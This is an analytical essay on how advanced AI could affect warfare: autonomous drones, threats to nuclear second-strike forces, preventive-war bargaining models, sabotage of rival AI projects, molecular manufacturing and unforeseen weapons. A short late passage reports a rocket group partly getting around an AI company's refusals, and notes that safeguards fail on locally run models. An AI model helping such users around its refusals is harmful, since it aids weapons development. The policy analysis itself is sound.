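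A more serious objection is that autonomous weapons are hard to define. Warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down missiles for decades, and many guided missiles find their own targets after launch. A software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference. A broad ban might also cover interceptor drones that pick out incoming Shaheds, one of the few cheap defences that work against them.

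The Red Cross's proposal avoids some of these problems by restricting weapons according to what they attack. It would ban insect-sized drones that hunt people but still allow interceptors. The boundary would still be unclear for a drone that attacks trucks, since trucks have drivers, and compliance would be about as hard to check. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, but armies lost little by accepting it, and autonomous drones are much more useful to them than those lasers.

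States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for land mines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russia's consent, and a ban might discourage exports and make the weapons less respectable. But it would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include Russia and the United States. In Ukraine, meanwhile, better jamming gives both armies more reason to use drones that choose their own targets.

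## Attacks on nuclear forces and the incentive to strike first

After Ukraine's drone attack on its bombers, Russia still had nuclear missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, so it was far from disarmed. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, "counterforce". Counterforce has never been a realistic way for one major nuclear power to win a war against another, because the victim could retaliate with whatever survived. Advanced AI might change that, and a government that expects this might act before it happens.

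### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Most nuclear powers protect it by keeping several kinds of weapon. The United States has silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the United States has no such trucks because Americans would not have accepted them on their roads.

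In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon explains that until nuclear weapons existed, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could threaten the population behind it. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares disputes between nuclear powers to auctions, because the side willing to run the greater risk can beat a stronger opponent.

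Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways an attacker could remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroy the weapons, disable the command system that would order their use, or intercept the missiles in flight. These work best together. A missile defence that could not stop a full Russian attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so a rival has reason to fear even a mediocre defence. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences partly for this reason.

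### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 14 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 14 submarines, and the outcomes are independent, there is about a 51% chance that at least one survives. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 14, the attacker would need a 99.6% chance against each. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

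The United States has 14 such submarines, but some are always in port, where they are easy to hit. If only eight were at sea, the chance that at least one survived would fall to 34%. Britain normally keeps one at sea, and its chance of surviving would be 5%.

The calculation also assumes that finding one submarine does not help the attacker find the next. But an attacker might rely on a single new sensor that works either against every submarine or against none. Each submarine would still have a 5% chance of surviving, but they would all survive or all be lost, so the chance that any survived would fall from 51% to 5%.

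The table adds a missile defence. It assumes that each surviving submarine fires 80 warheads and that the defence has the same, independent chance of stopping each one.

| Share of warheads the defence stops | Average number that land | Chance that at least one lands, if submarines survive independently | The same chance, if all survive or none do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56 | 51% | 5% |
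| 90% | 5.6 | 51% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.56 | 32% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.056 | 5% | 3% |

A defence that stops 90% of warheads barely changes the chance that at least one will get through, but it cuts the average number of explosions tenfold. Strategists disagree about how much that matters. Most academic theorists think no gain is worth losing even a few cities. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a study published by Japan's defence research institute, notes that optimists expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter, since an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it.

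The last column looks the most tempting to an attacker, but it carries a 5% chance that the sensor fails and all 14 submarines survive with 1,120 warheads. Interceptors can also fail together, because a decoy that works against one may work against the others.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and engineers have spent decades making the boats quiet. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. AI could make them easier to find by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that can sometimes detect a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could then follow each boat.

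A navy hiding its submarines could jam these sensors, attack them, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard them. If the oceans became transparent, submarines could even move to large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, a suggestion that Fearon credits to a colleague. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland to reach the open Atlantic.

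AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model. An attacker would not need a launcher's exact position if AI could narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard entirely with nuclear weapons.

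Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Launcher crews can drive at night or under cloud, build decoy trucks, and hang netting over the roads. A country with much weaker AI than its rival could do all of this to keep its launchers hidden. But decoys stop working if the rival learns to recognise them, and the crews may not find out when this happens.

### Command systems and missile defence

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which an attacker may be able to find but not destroy. Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattack. An intruder might delay an order to retaliate until missiles reach the launchers, but outsiders cannot tell whether the system has the flaws this would require.

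States can disconnect critical computers from other networks, and Fearon expects them to become stricter about this. They can also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker could not rehearse an attack on these safeguards, because a test on the real network might look like the start of a war.

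Missile defence has to track and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound within half an hour. AI could improve tracking, help to tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Attackers can respond by using more decoys, missiles that manoeuvre, or weapons other than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a desperate state might smuggle nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

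Most of these countermeasures make accidents more likely. Trucks that drive faster crash more often. A government that fears an attack on its command system may let junior officers launch missiles, and one that fears an attack on its silos may plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

### The debate over AI and nuclear deterrence

*The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 paper by the political scientists Lieber and Press, argued that computers had already weakened the two main ways of protecting a nuclear arsenal. More accurate missiles made hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors made mobile weapons easier to find. Lieber and Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. They wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.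 Their argument predates modern language models and does not assume very capable AI.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that deterrence will probably survive AI, because an attacker would have to solve all these problems at once, without a test, against an enemy trying to mislead it. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon agrees, and adds that nobody could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may help the hider more than the searcher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

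Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles have been mainly financial. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices for silos and submarines. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral taboo against launching one.

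The cost estimate seems too optimistic. Pimpale bases it on two rocket companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration. If AI did all of that work for free and nothing else changed, rockets would be two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some of these savings, because many expensive components are made only of cheap materials, but does not assume that robots will improve.

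The comparison of missiles with interceptors has a similar problem. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, until AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, while the tenfold reduction in the forecast would only make the two prices equal. Any given interceptor in orbit is usually over the wrong part of the world, so many are needed for each missile. In 2003 the American Physical Society estimated that stopping a single missile soon after launch would take a thousand or more. Even at $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost at least $100 million, compared with $1 million for the missile. A first strike that destroyed most of the missiles would leave fewer to intercept, but the interceptors' price advantage would still have to be far larger than tenfold.

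The optimists' case also has a weakness, because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open a period in which one side can attack and the other has not yet adapted. The threatened country could see new satellites and interceptors, but it might not detect software that found launchers in data the United States already collects, and so would not know that it needed more decoys. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons only give a country without comparable AI more time. That may be true, but the time could be long if the country leading in AI has to build most of its new forces in ordinary factories.

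### Golden Dome and larger arsenals

President Trump's plan for a national missile defence, called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in space. In May 2025 he put its cost at $175 billion and promised it within about three years. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two figures are probably for very different systems. Rivals have reason to start building new missiles before they know which system the United States will build, because missiles take years to produce.

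Some of this build-up has already begun, and New START no longer limits American or Russian warheads. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) reported that China was on course to double its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years. The Pentagon projected at the time that China would have at least 1,500 by 2035. *WMD* (2025), a chapter from the US National Defense University, predicts that the three-sided build-up, together with one power's interest in blocking attacks instead of only threatening to punish them, will set off a new arms race. The automated industry that MacAskill and Moorhouse envisage could make all three arsenals many times larger.

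Adding more weapons of the same kind protects a country against some threats better than others. If the attacker has to find each submarine separately, and each has a 5% chance of surviving, doubling the fleet from 14 to 28 would raise the chance that at least one survives from 51% to 76%. Against a sensor that finds either all of them or none, the chance would stay at 5%. Adding a second kind of weapon that also had a 5% chance of surviving, but took a different breakthrough to find, would raise the chance that at least one weapon survives to almost 10%. A country worried about unexpected breakthroughs should therefore prefer adding different kinds of weapons to adding more of the same kind.

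### Why a shift in power can cause war

Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight at all, when they could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing in advance to roughly the division it would produce. One of his answers was that a rising state may promise to be generous, but it cannot commit itself to keeping that promise and will have no reason to keep it once it is strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that this problem leads to war when shifts in power are large and rapid.

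Take a declining state A and a rising state B that are dividing something worth 1 in total, now and in the future. If A fights now, it wins everything with probability p₁ and pays a cost c_A. If it waits, B can offer it everything today, but today is only a fraction 1 − d of the total, where d is the weight on the future. From then on, B could get 1 − p₂ − c_B by fighting, where p₂ is A's later chance of winning and c_B is B's cost. B will therefore leave A no more than p₂ + c_B. A attacks if

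p₁ − c_A > (1 − d) + d(p₂ + c_B)

Suppose d is 0.9 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A's chance of winning is now 0.8, so fighting is worth 0.7 to it. If that chance is about to fall to 0.2, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and A attacks. If it will fall only to 0.74, waiting can be worth as much as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.856, and A has no need to fight. A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.57.

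The same condition follows from Powell's account, in which a state must get at least as much from peace as it could secure by force. Rearranged, it is

(p₁ − c_A) + d(1 − p₂ − c_B) > 1

The left side adds what A can secure by fighting now to what B could secure by fighting later. If A's chance falls to 0.2, the sum is 0.7 + 0.63 = 1.33, which is more than there is to share. If it falls only to 0.74, the sum is 0.844, and a bargain is possible.

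The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 took place in ten yearly steps of 0.06, there would be a division at every step that both sides preferred to war. If AI made the same fall happen in one year, no such division would exist. Faster progress could therefore cause a war even if slower progress would have led to the same final balance of power.

A first-strike advantage works in the same way. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a state that lets its rival strike first suffers a sudden loss of power. If two countries could each disarm the other, they would face this problem in every serious crisis. Fearon considers mutual fear of a first strike a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned attack in peacetime.

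The threat of nuclear retaliation makes A less likely to attack, because it raises the cost of fighting. In the example where A's chance of winning falls to 0.2, A attacks only if its cost of fighting is below 0.43. If B can destroy A's cities, the cost is far higher, and A will probably accept its decline. The theory is most worrying when B's weapons are vulnerable, or when A can attack in a way too limited to provoke a nuclear reply.

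The rising state could also limit its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states have created demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes to avoid being attacked. A country ahead in AI might accept a treaty capping interceptors for the same reason. Pimpale doubts this, because only the country behind would seem to gain from such a treaty. But the leader would gain too if the alternative were war, provided it believed its rival's threat to attack and the rival could verify that the cap was being kept.

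### "Wonder weapons" and sabotage

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) warned that AI as capable as people might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not respond with a cyberattack of its own. In the model, such a weapon would correspond to a very large fall in p₂ within a single period.

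Fearon thinks this is unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack, since even a brilliant new weapon would not protect its owner's cities from nuclear bombs. His argument is persuasive about conquest, but leaders who believe otherwise may still race or attack. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection that expectations about AI matter more for stability than anyone's actual progress. Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants who thought that being first would bring a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

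In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this fear into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to build AI far beyond human abilities, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres, and no state would try because each would know this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that a superpower would threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should make the threats as stable as they can.

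Successful sabotage could spread a one-year shift in power over several years. Judging by the model, that would make war less likely. But under mutual assured destruction, governments retaliate against an attack that everyone can see, whereas they would have to carry out sabotage before anyone is sure what the rival has. Governments already struggle to judge progress inside AI companies, so they may attack a project that threatened nobody, or wait until the dangerous system exists and copies of it may be stored elsewhere.

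Mueller also argues that an attack small enough to hide and deny may do little damage, while one large enough to stop a major programme could start a war. Each side has good reason to bury or duplicate its data centres, which would protect them from sabotage and so weaken the deterrence that the proposal depends on. Mueller suggests that China might not want to attack at all, because its leaders could let American companies develop the technology first, steal what they learn, and try to put it to better use.

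### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

One close historical test of the incentive to strike first is the four years when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for preventive strikes, but the United States did not attack.

Winter-Levy argues that American leaders did not strike first because they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and because they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. The United States also had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, with about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in reply. The first Soviet bomb also looked distant, because the CIA thought it would most probably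 come in 1953.

The theory can accommodate this. Suppose that America's chance of winning was going to fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The two sums in the rearranged condition come to 1.06 if each side's costs are 0.1, so the United States should have attacked, but only 0.68 if each side's costs are 0.3, in which case it should have waited. Nobody measured these quantities at the time, so almost any outcome could be made to fit the theory, and the case neither confirms nor refutes it.

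American officials continued to consider whether to strike first after the Soviet test, while their arsenal was still far larger than the Soviet Union's. NSC-68, a secret policy review of 1950, rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.

States have been more willing to attack when they expected retaliation they could bear. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be much riskier, because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

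## Molecular manufacturing and weapons nobody has foreseen

Forecasts of a drone for every person, or of interceptors at a hundredth of today's price, depend on manufacturing becoming far cheaper. Atomically precise manufacturing could achieve this by guiding individual reactive molecules into place, so that the designer decides where each atom goes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the goal as a 3D printer that can assemble almost any stable structure, though nobody has built one.

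### Drexler's argument from living cells

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such machines in a 1981 paper and worked out designs in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He started from the fact that living cells already contain something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids one at a time in the order specified by a copy of a gene. Bacterial ribosomes join up to about 20 a second, and some bacteria copy themselves in 20 minutes. The laws of physics therefore allow molecular machines that build precise structures, including more machines like themselves.

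The example of ribosomes proves less than Drexler needs, because they work in water and make only proteins, whereas he wanted stiff machines that could build with materials such as diamond. In his design for a desktop-sized factory, tiny devices press reactive molecules onto a growing part, and conveyors carry the parts to larger and larger devices that join them into a finished product.

The factory would need an enormous number of these devices. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so one device placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to assemble them. Other machines would have to build the devices, so early discussions focused on machines that copy themselves.

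### Drexler against Smalley, 2001 to 2003

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the idea in September 2001. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American, argues that Drexler's robots will never arrive. Drexler and several colleagues published a rebuttal that year, and *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the four letters that ended the dispute.

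| Smalley's objection | Drexler's reply |
| --- | --- |
| "Fat fingers": controlling a reaction would take an arm for every nearby atom, and the arms would not fit into a space one nanometre wide | Atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so a device has to position only the reacting molecules |
| "Sticky fingers": an atom would stick to the arm that carried it | This is true of some reactions, so engineers would use others |
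| Precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, and enzymes need water, in which nobody can make steel or silicon crystals | Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without a liquid |
| Pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, so the list of usable ones would be very short | Engineers could change the molecules, their positions or the product |
| A robot that copies itself would have to detect and correct its own errors | Computers and spare components would handle errors, as in other complex machines |

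Drexler had the stronger argument about whether a molecular assembler needs fingers, since ribosomes build proteins without them. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, because many work in organic solvents. His doubt about how many chemical reactions an assembler could use was much better founded. Drexler could cite calculations but no experiments, and their exchange of letters could not settle the question.

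Drexler and Smalley also disagreed about the danger. Drexler wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. If several governments believed this, it would encourage an arms race. In the last letter, Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children with stories of self-replicating robots.

### The 2006 assessment

Drexler had asked for an independent review, and in December 2003 Congress ordered one. Congress asked about "molecular self-assembly", in which components come together without anything positioning them, but the committee also examined the broader question of molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that the case for molecular manufacturing used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be. Many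 of the key ideas had no experimental support, and the designs required tools that did not yet exist.

The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket space travel, which came 54 years before Sputnik, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute, whose *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called this "quite good compared to previous reports", though some of the institute's allies had hoped for more.

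### What researchers have built by 2026

Protein design has advanced furthest. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature, and South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on a designed protein particle in 2022. AI models now do much of this design. DNA is another building material. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand into almost any flat shape, and in 2018 researchers in Munich built a 25-nanometre DNA arm that they could turn with an electric field. Both methods depend on self-assembly in water and usually produce soft structures. In 2003 Drexler suggested using molecular machines of this kind to build stiffer and more capable ones.

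Scanning-probe microscopes, which move a fine tip or surface with sub-atomic precision, come closer to his original idea. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Those atoms were only loosely attached to the metal beneath, however, and strong chemical bonds are much harder to control.

The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies can now make such bonds one at a time. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Tall molecules stand on a silicon surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The researchers remove a cap with a voltage, lower a silicon chip until the carbon bonds to it, and pull the chip away with the carbon attached. This happens in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They placed nine pairs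 in the shape of an X and also joined pairs into four-atom chains. Single steps worked between 84% and 97% of the time.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used similar molecules to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence. Their first tool sometimes added carbon when they wanted to remove silicon. A new version, which differed mainly in having a carbon atom in place of germanium, removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

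These results refute Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together will mostly give the wrong reaction, at least for a few reactions. Manufacturing would need many more reactions and far higher success rates. At a 93% success rate per step, a part that needed 100 steps would come out right roughly once in a thousand attempts. Blue and colleagues could remove some stray atoms afterwards, which is a start on correcting errors.

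### Cheap weapons, tiny weapons and self-copying machines

The simplest military use of a desktop factory would be to make existing weapons cheaply and in large numbers. If each factory could make another in a day, one would become about a million in 20 days, given enough energy and raw material. Governments could no longer rely on spotting large plants or orders for special parts to detect weapons production. A nuclear bomb would still need uranium or plutonium, because rearranging atoms does not turn one element into another, but the equipment for producing them might become cheap.

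Atomic precision would also allow much smaller devices, including the tiny armed robots that worried Altmann. A self-replicating machine that could live on materials in the environment might spread like a germ that nothing had evolved to resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this danger alongside non-biological viruses and mirror bacteria.

In the 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not require the runaway replicators Drexler had warned of in 1986. A factory can make parts for another factory while bolted to a table and dependent on outside power, purified chemicals and instructions. A free-living replicator would have to carry equipment for finding fuel, processing raw materials and moving about, which would make it harder to design and worse at making anything else. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*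 (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway replicators had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

That is a good argument against an accident, since a factory without those abilities could not escape and multiply. It applies less to someone who builds a replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that this might be possible, though very difficult, and wanted it banned. They thought ordinary weapons made in such factories were the greater concern because governments would have more reason to pay for them.

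### What AI could change within a decade

The last column of the table is a rough judgment, since no one has a reliable way to forecast this field.

| Capability | Does physics allow it? | Who is working on it? | Prospects by 2036 if AI speeds up research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New proteins and DNA devices | Yes, they exist | Many laboratories | Far more capable ones are very likely |
| Small solid structures built atom by atom | Yes, they exist | A few companies and universities | Larger and more reliable ones are likely |
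| A desktop factory | Probably, but its performance is unknown | CBN aims at commercial 3D manufacturing, but nobody has built a factory | Unlikely, but not negligible |
| A non-biological machine that copies itself in the wild | Cells suggest so | No known project | Very unlikely |

Governments already fund some of the early steps. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company helped fund CBN's work. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) acknowledges support from DARPA, the US Army Research Office and the Department of Energy for research on atomically precise fabrication at the American company Zyvex Labs. That research is meant for electronics and is not evidence of a secret weapons programme.

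AI can help run the microscopes as well as design the molecules. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) reports that researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to pull single molecules out of a layer and move silver atoms. It adds that atomic manufacturing would need a whole system that recognises what the microscope shows and decides what to do next.

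Simulation cannot yet replace the experiments. Calculations for CBN's first tool showed two bonds of almost equal strength, so it was unclear which would break. The tool transferred its carbon 54% of the time on a bare silicon surface and more than 90% of the time on a prepared one. The first machines would also have to be built with slow tools. If a microscope placed 100 pairs of atoms a day without a mistake, a device of a million atoms would take almost 14 years. Many microscopes could share the work, and AI might find a much faster route using proteins. The industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect could begin with ordinary robots, so it does not depend on molecular manufacturing.

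### September 1933

Molecular manufacturing has had critics and defenders for decades, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that technologies nobody has imagined might outnumber the ones it lists. It adds that even a careful forecaster in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main problems.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech. Within days, by his later account, he saw how atoms might be made to release power while he was crossing a street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split or transform more atoms, and the reaction would multiply.

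Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, firing charged particles at atoms, because nearly all the particles missed. Szilard did not know which element would work until fission was discovered in December 1938. The first bomb test came almost 12 years after Szilard's idea. At ten times the speed, the gap would have been about 14 months.

The atomic bomb was also partly foreseen. H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. But physicists then knew of no mechanism for such a bomb, so a government could hardly have told Wells's prediction from the many that came to nothing.

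Inventors promised a death ray throughout the 1920s, and Britain's Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anyone who could use one to kill a sheep at 100 yards, but nobody won the money. When the ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt about the idea in 1935, his colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that it would take far too much power, and the two suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead. In 1998 physicists in Texas reported that X-rays could release the energy stored in a form of hafnium. The Pentagon paid for research on it, but other physicists could not reproduce the effect. An inventor's confidence and an expert's dismissal are both weak evidence of whether a weapon will be developed.

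### Preparing without knowing the weapon

Some warning signs do not depend on the kind of weapon. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. Analysts could watch any field for a similar stop in publication, and for sudden recruitment or unexplained demand for electricity. A stop in publication would be weaker evidence in a field where companies already keep their best research private.

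Protection that wasn't designed for a particular weapon can also work against an unforeseen one. In Nagasaki, a few hundred people survived almost directly beneath the explosion because they were in tunnels dug as shelters from ordinary air raids. But most people were not in the tunnels, and the city was still destroyed. Spare hospital capacity and stocks of food would similarly reduce, but not eliminate, the harm from many kinds of attack.

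Treaties can limit effects instead of devices. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include future weapons as destructive as the atomic bomb. A 1977 convention bans hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, so it covers artificial earthquakes even though nobody knows how to use them as a weapon. The convention was only partly preventive, because the United States had already seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to prolong the monsoon.

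Bans on weapons that do not yet exist are difficult to verify, because inspectors do not know what to look for. When the Soviet Union proposed a general ban on new weapons of mass destruction in 1975, Western governments preferred to negotiate over each weapon once they could identify it. That approach makes treaties clearer but delays any ban until the weapon is known. A less ambitious rule, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether any new weapon they develop or buy would be lawful. But each government reviews its own weapons, and many do not do so systematically.

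### Whether the argument could justify anything

Nobody can disprove the claim that an unforeseen weapon is possible, because if none appears, a believer can always say that it has not appeared yet. People could use the same claim to justify banning research, watching everyone or attacking a rival. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy civilisation, and considered whether constant surveillance of everybody might be the only protection.

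A claim about how often such weapons appear is easier to test. Suppose that nuclear weapons were the only surprise of this kind in the past century, and that surprises keep pace with technological progress. A decade with a century's worth of progress would then bring one surprise on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. But a single case is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one surprise every 4,000 years to more than five a century. Several decades' worth of progress without a surprise would justify lowering the estimate.

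Even with a high estimate of the risk, policymakers would not know which research to stop. An unknown discovery might be a defence, as radar was, and a ban broad enough to prevent every unknown weapon would also prevent unknown defences. The argument is strongest as an extra reason for measures that known dangers would already justify. It is weakest when someone uses it to justify a war or permanent surveillance, because the harm is then certain and the benefit depends on preventing a weapon that nobody can describe.

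## Ways to delay weapons or speed up the response

Governments can try to delay new weapons or their spread, reach arms control agreements sooner, or have defences ready earlier. Most proposals do only one of these things, and some work only for weapons that need rare materials or large industrial plants.

### Safeguards, staged release and control of materials

An AI company can train its model to refuse help with weapons, monitor accounts for misuse, and give a new model first to people it trusts. These measures can start immediately, and they stop some attackers. Anthropic, for example, blocked many but not all of the Yemeni rocket group's requests. These safeguards fail when users run a model on their own hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

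Control of materials has a better record. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many observers once expected. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute article, governments could enforce non-proliferation because bombs depend on enriched uranium, but enforcement also took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, none of which worked perfectly. Bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can impose and enforce the ban, and they tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but computer code crossed borders too easily. The US government had more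 success against online gambling in 2006, when it stopped banks and card companies from handling the payments. Companies that make DNA to order are a similar point of control for pathogens, but malicious software has no obvious equivalent.

### The adaptation buffer

Controlling materials works poorly for AI because the cost of matching any given capability keeps falling. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes limits on the most advanced models from limits on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Governments can find the huge computing clusters that the most advanced models need, but a capability that needs such a cluster today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. If the cost fell tenfold a year, for instance, a $100 million capability would cost $100,000 after three years.

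Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore wants governments to treat the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a period when they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, add new AI abilities to defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against biological weapons, they could tighten DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

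Governments and companies can give defenders more time by predicting dangerous capabilities before they appear and by delaying the release of open-weight models that have them. Suppose an open-weight model would match a dangerous capability six months after the capability first appears. If tests predicted the capability three months in advance and developers delayed the open release by three months, defenders would have a year instead of six months.

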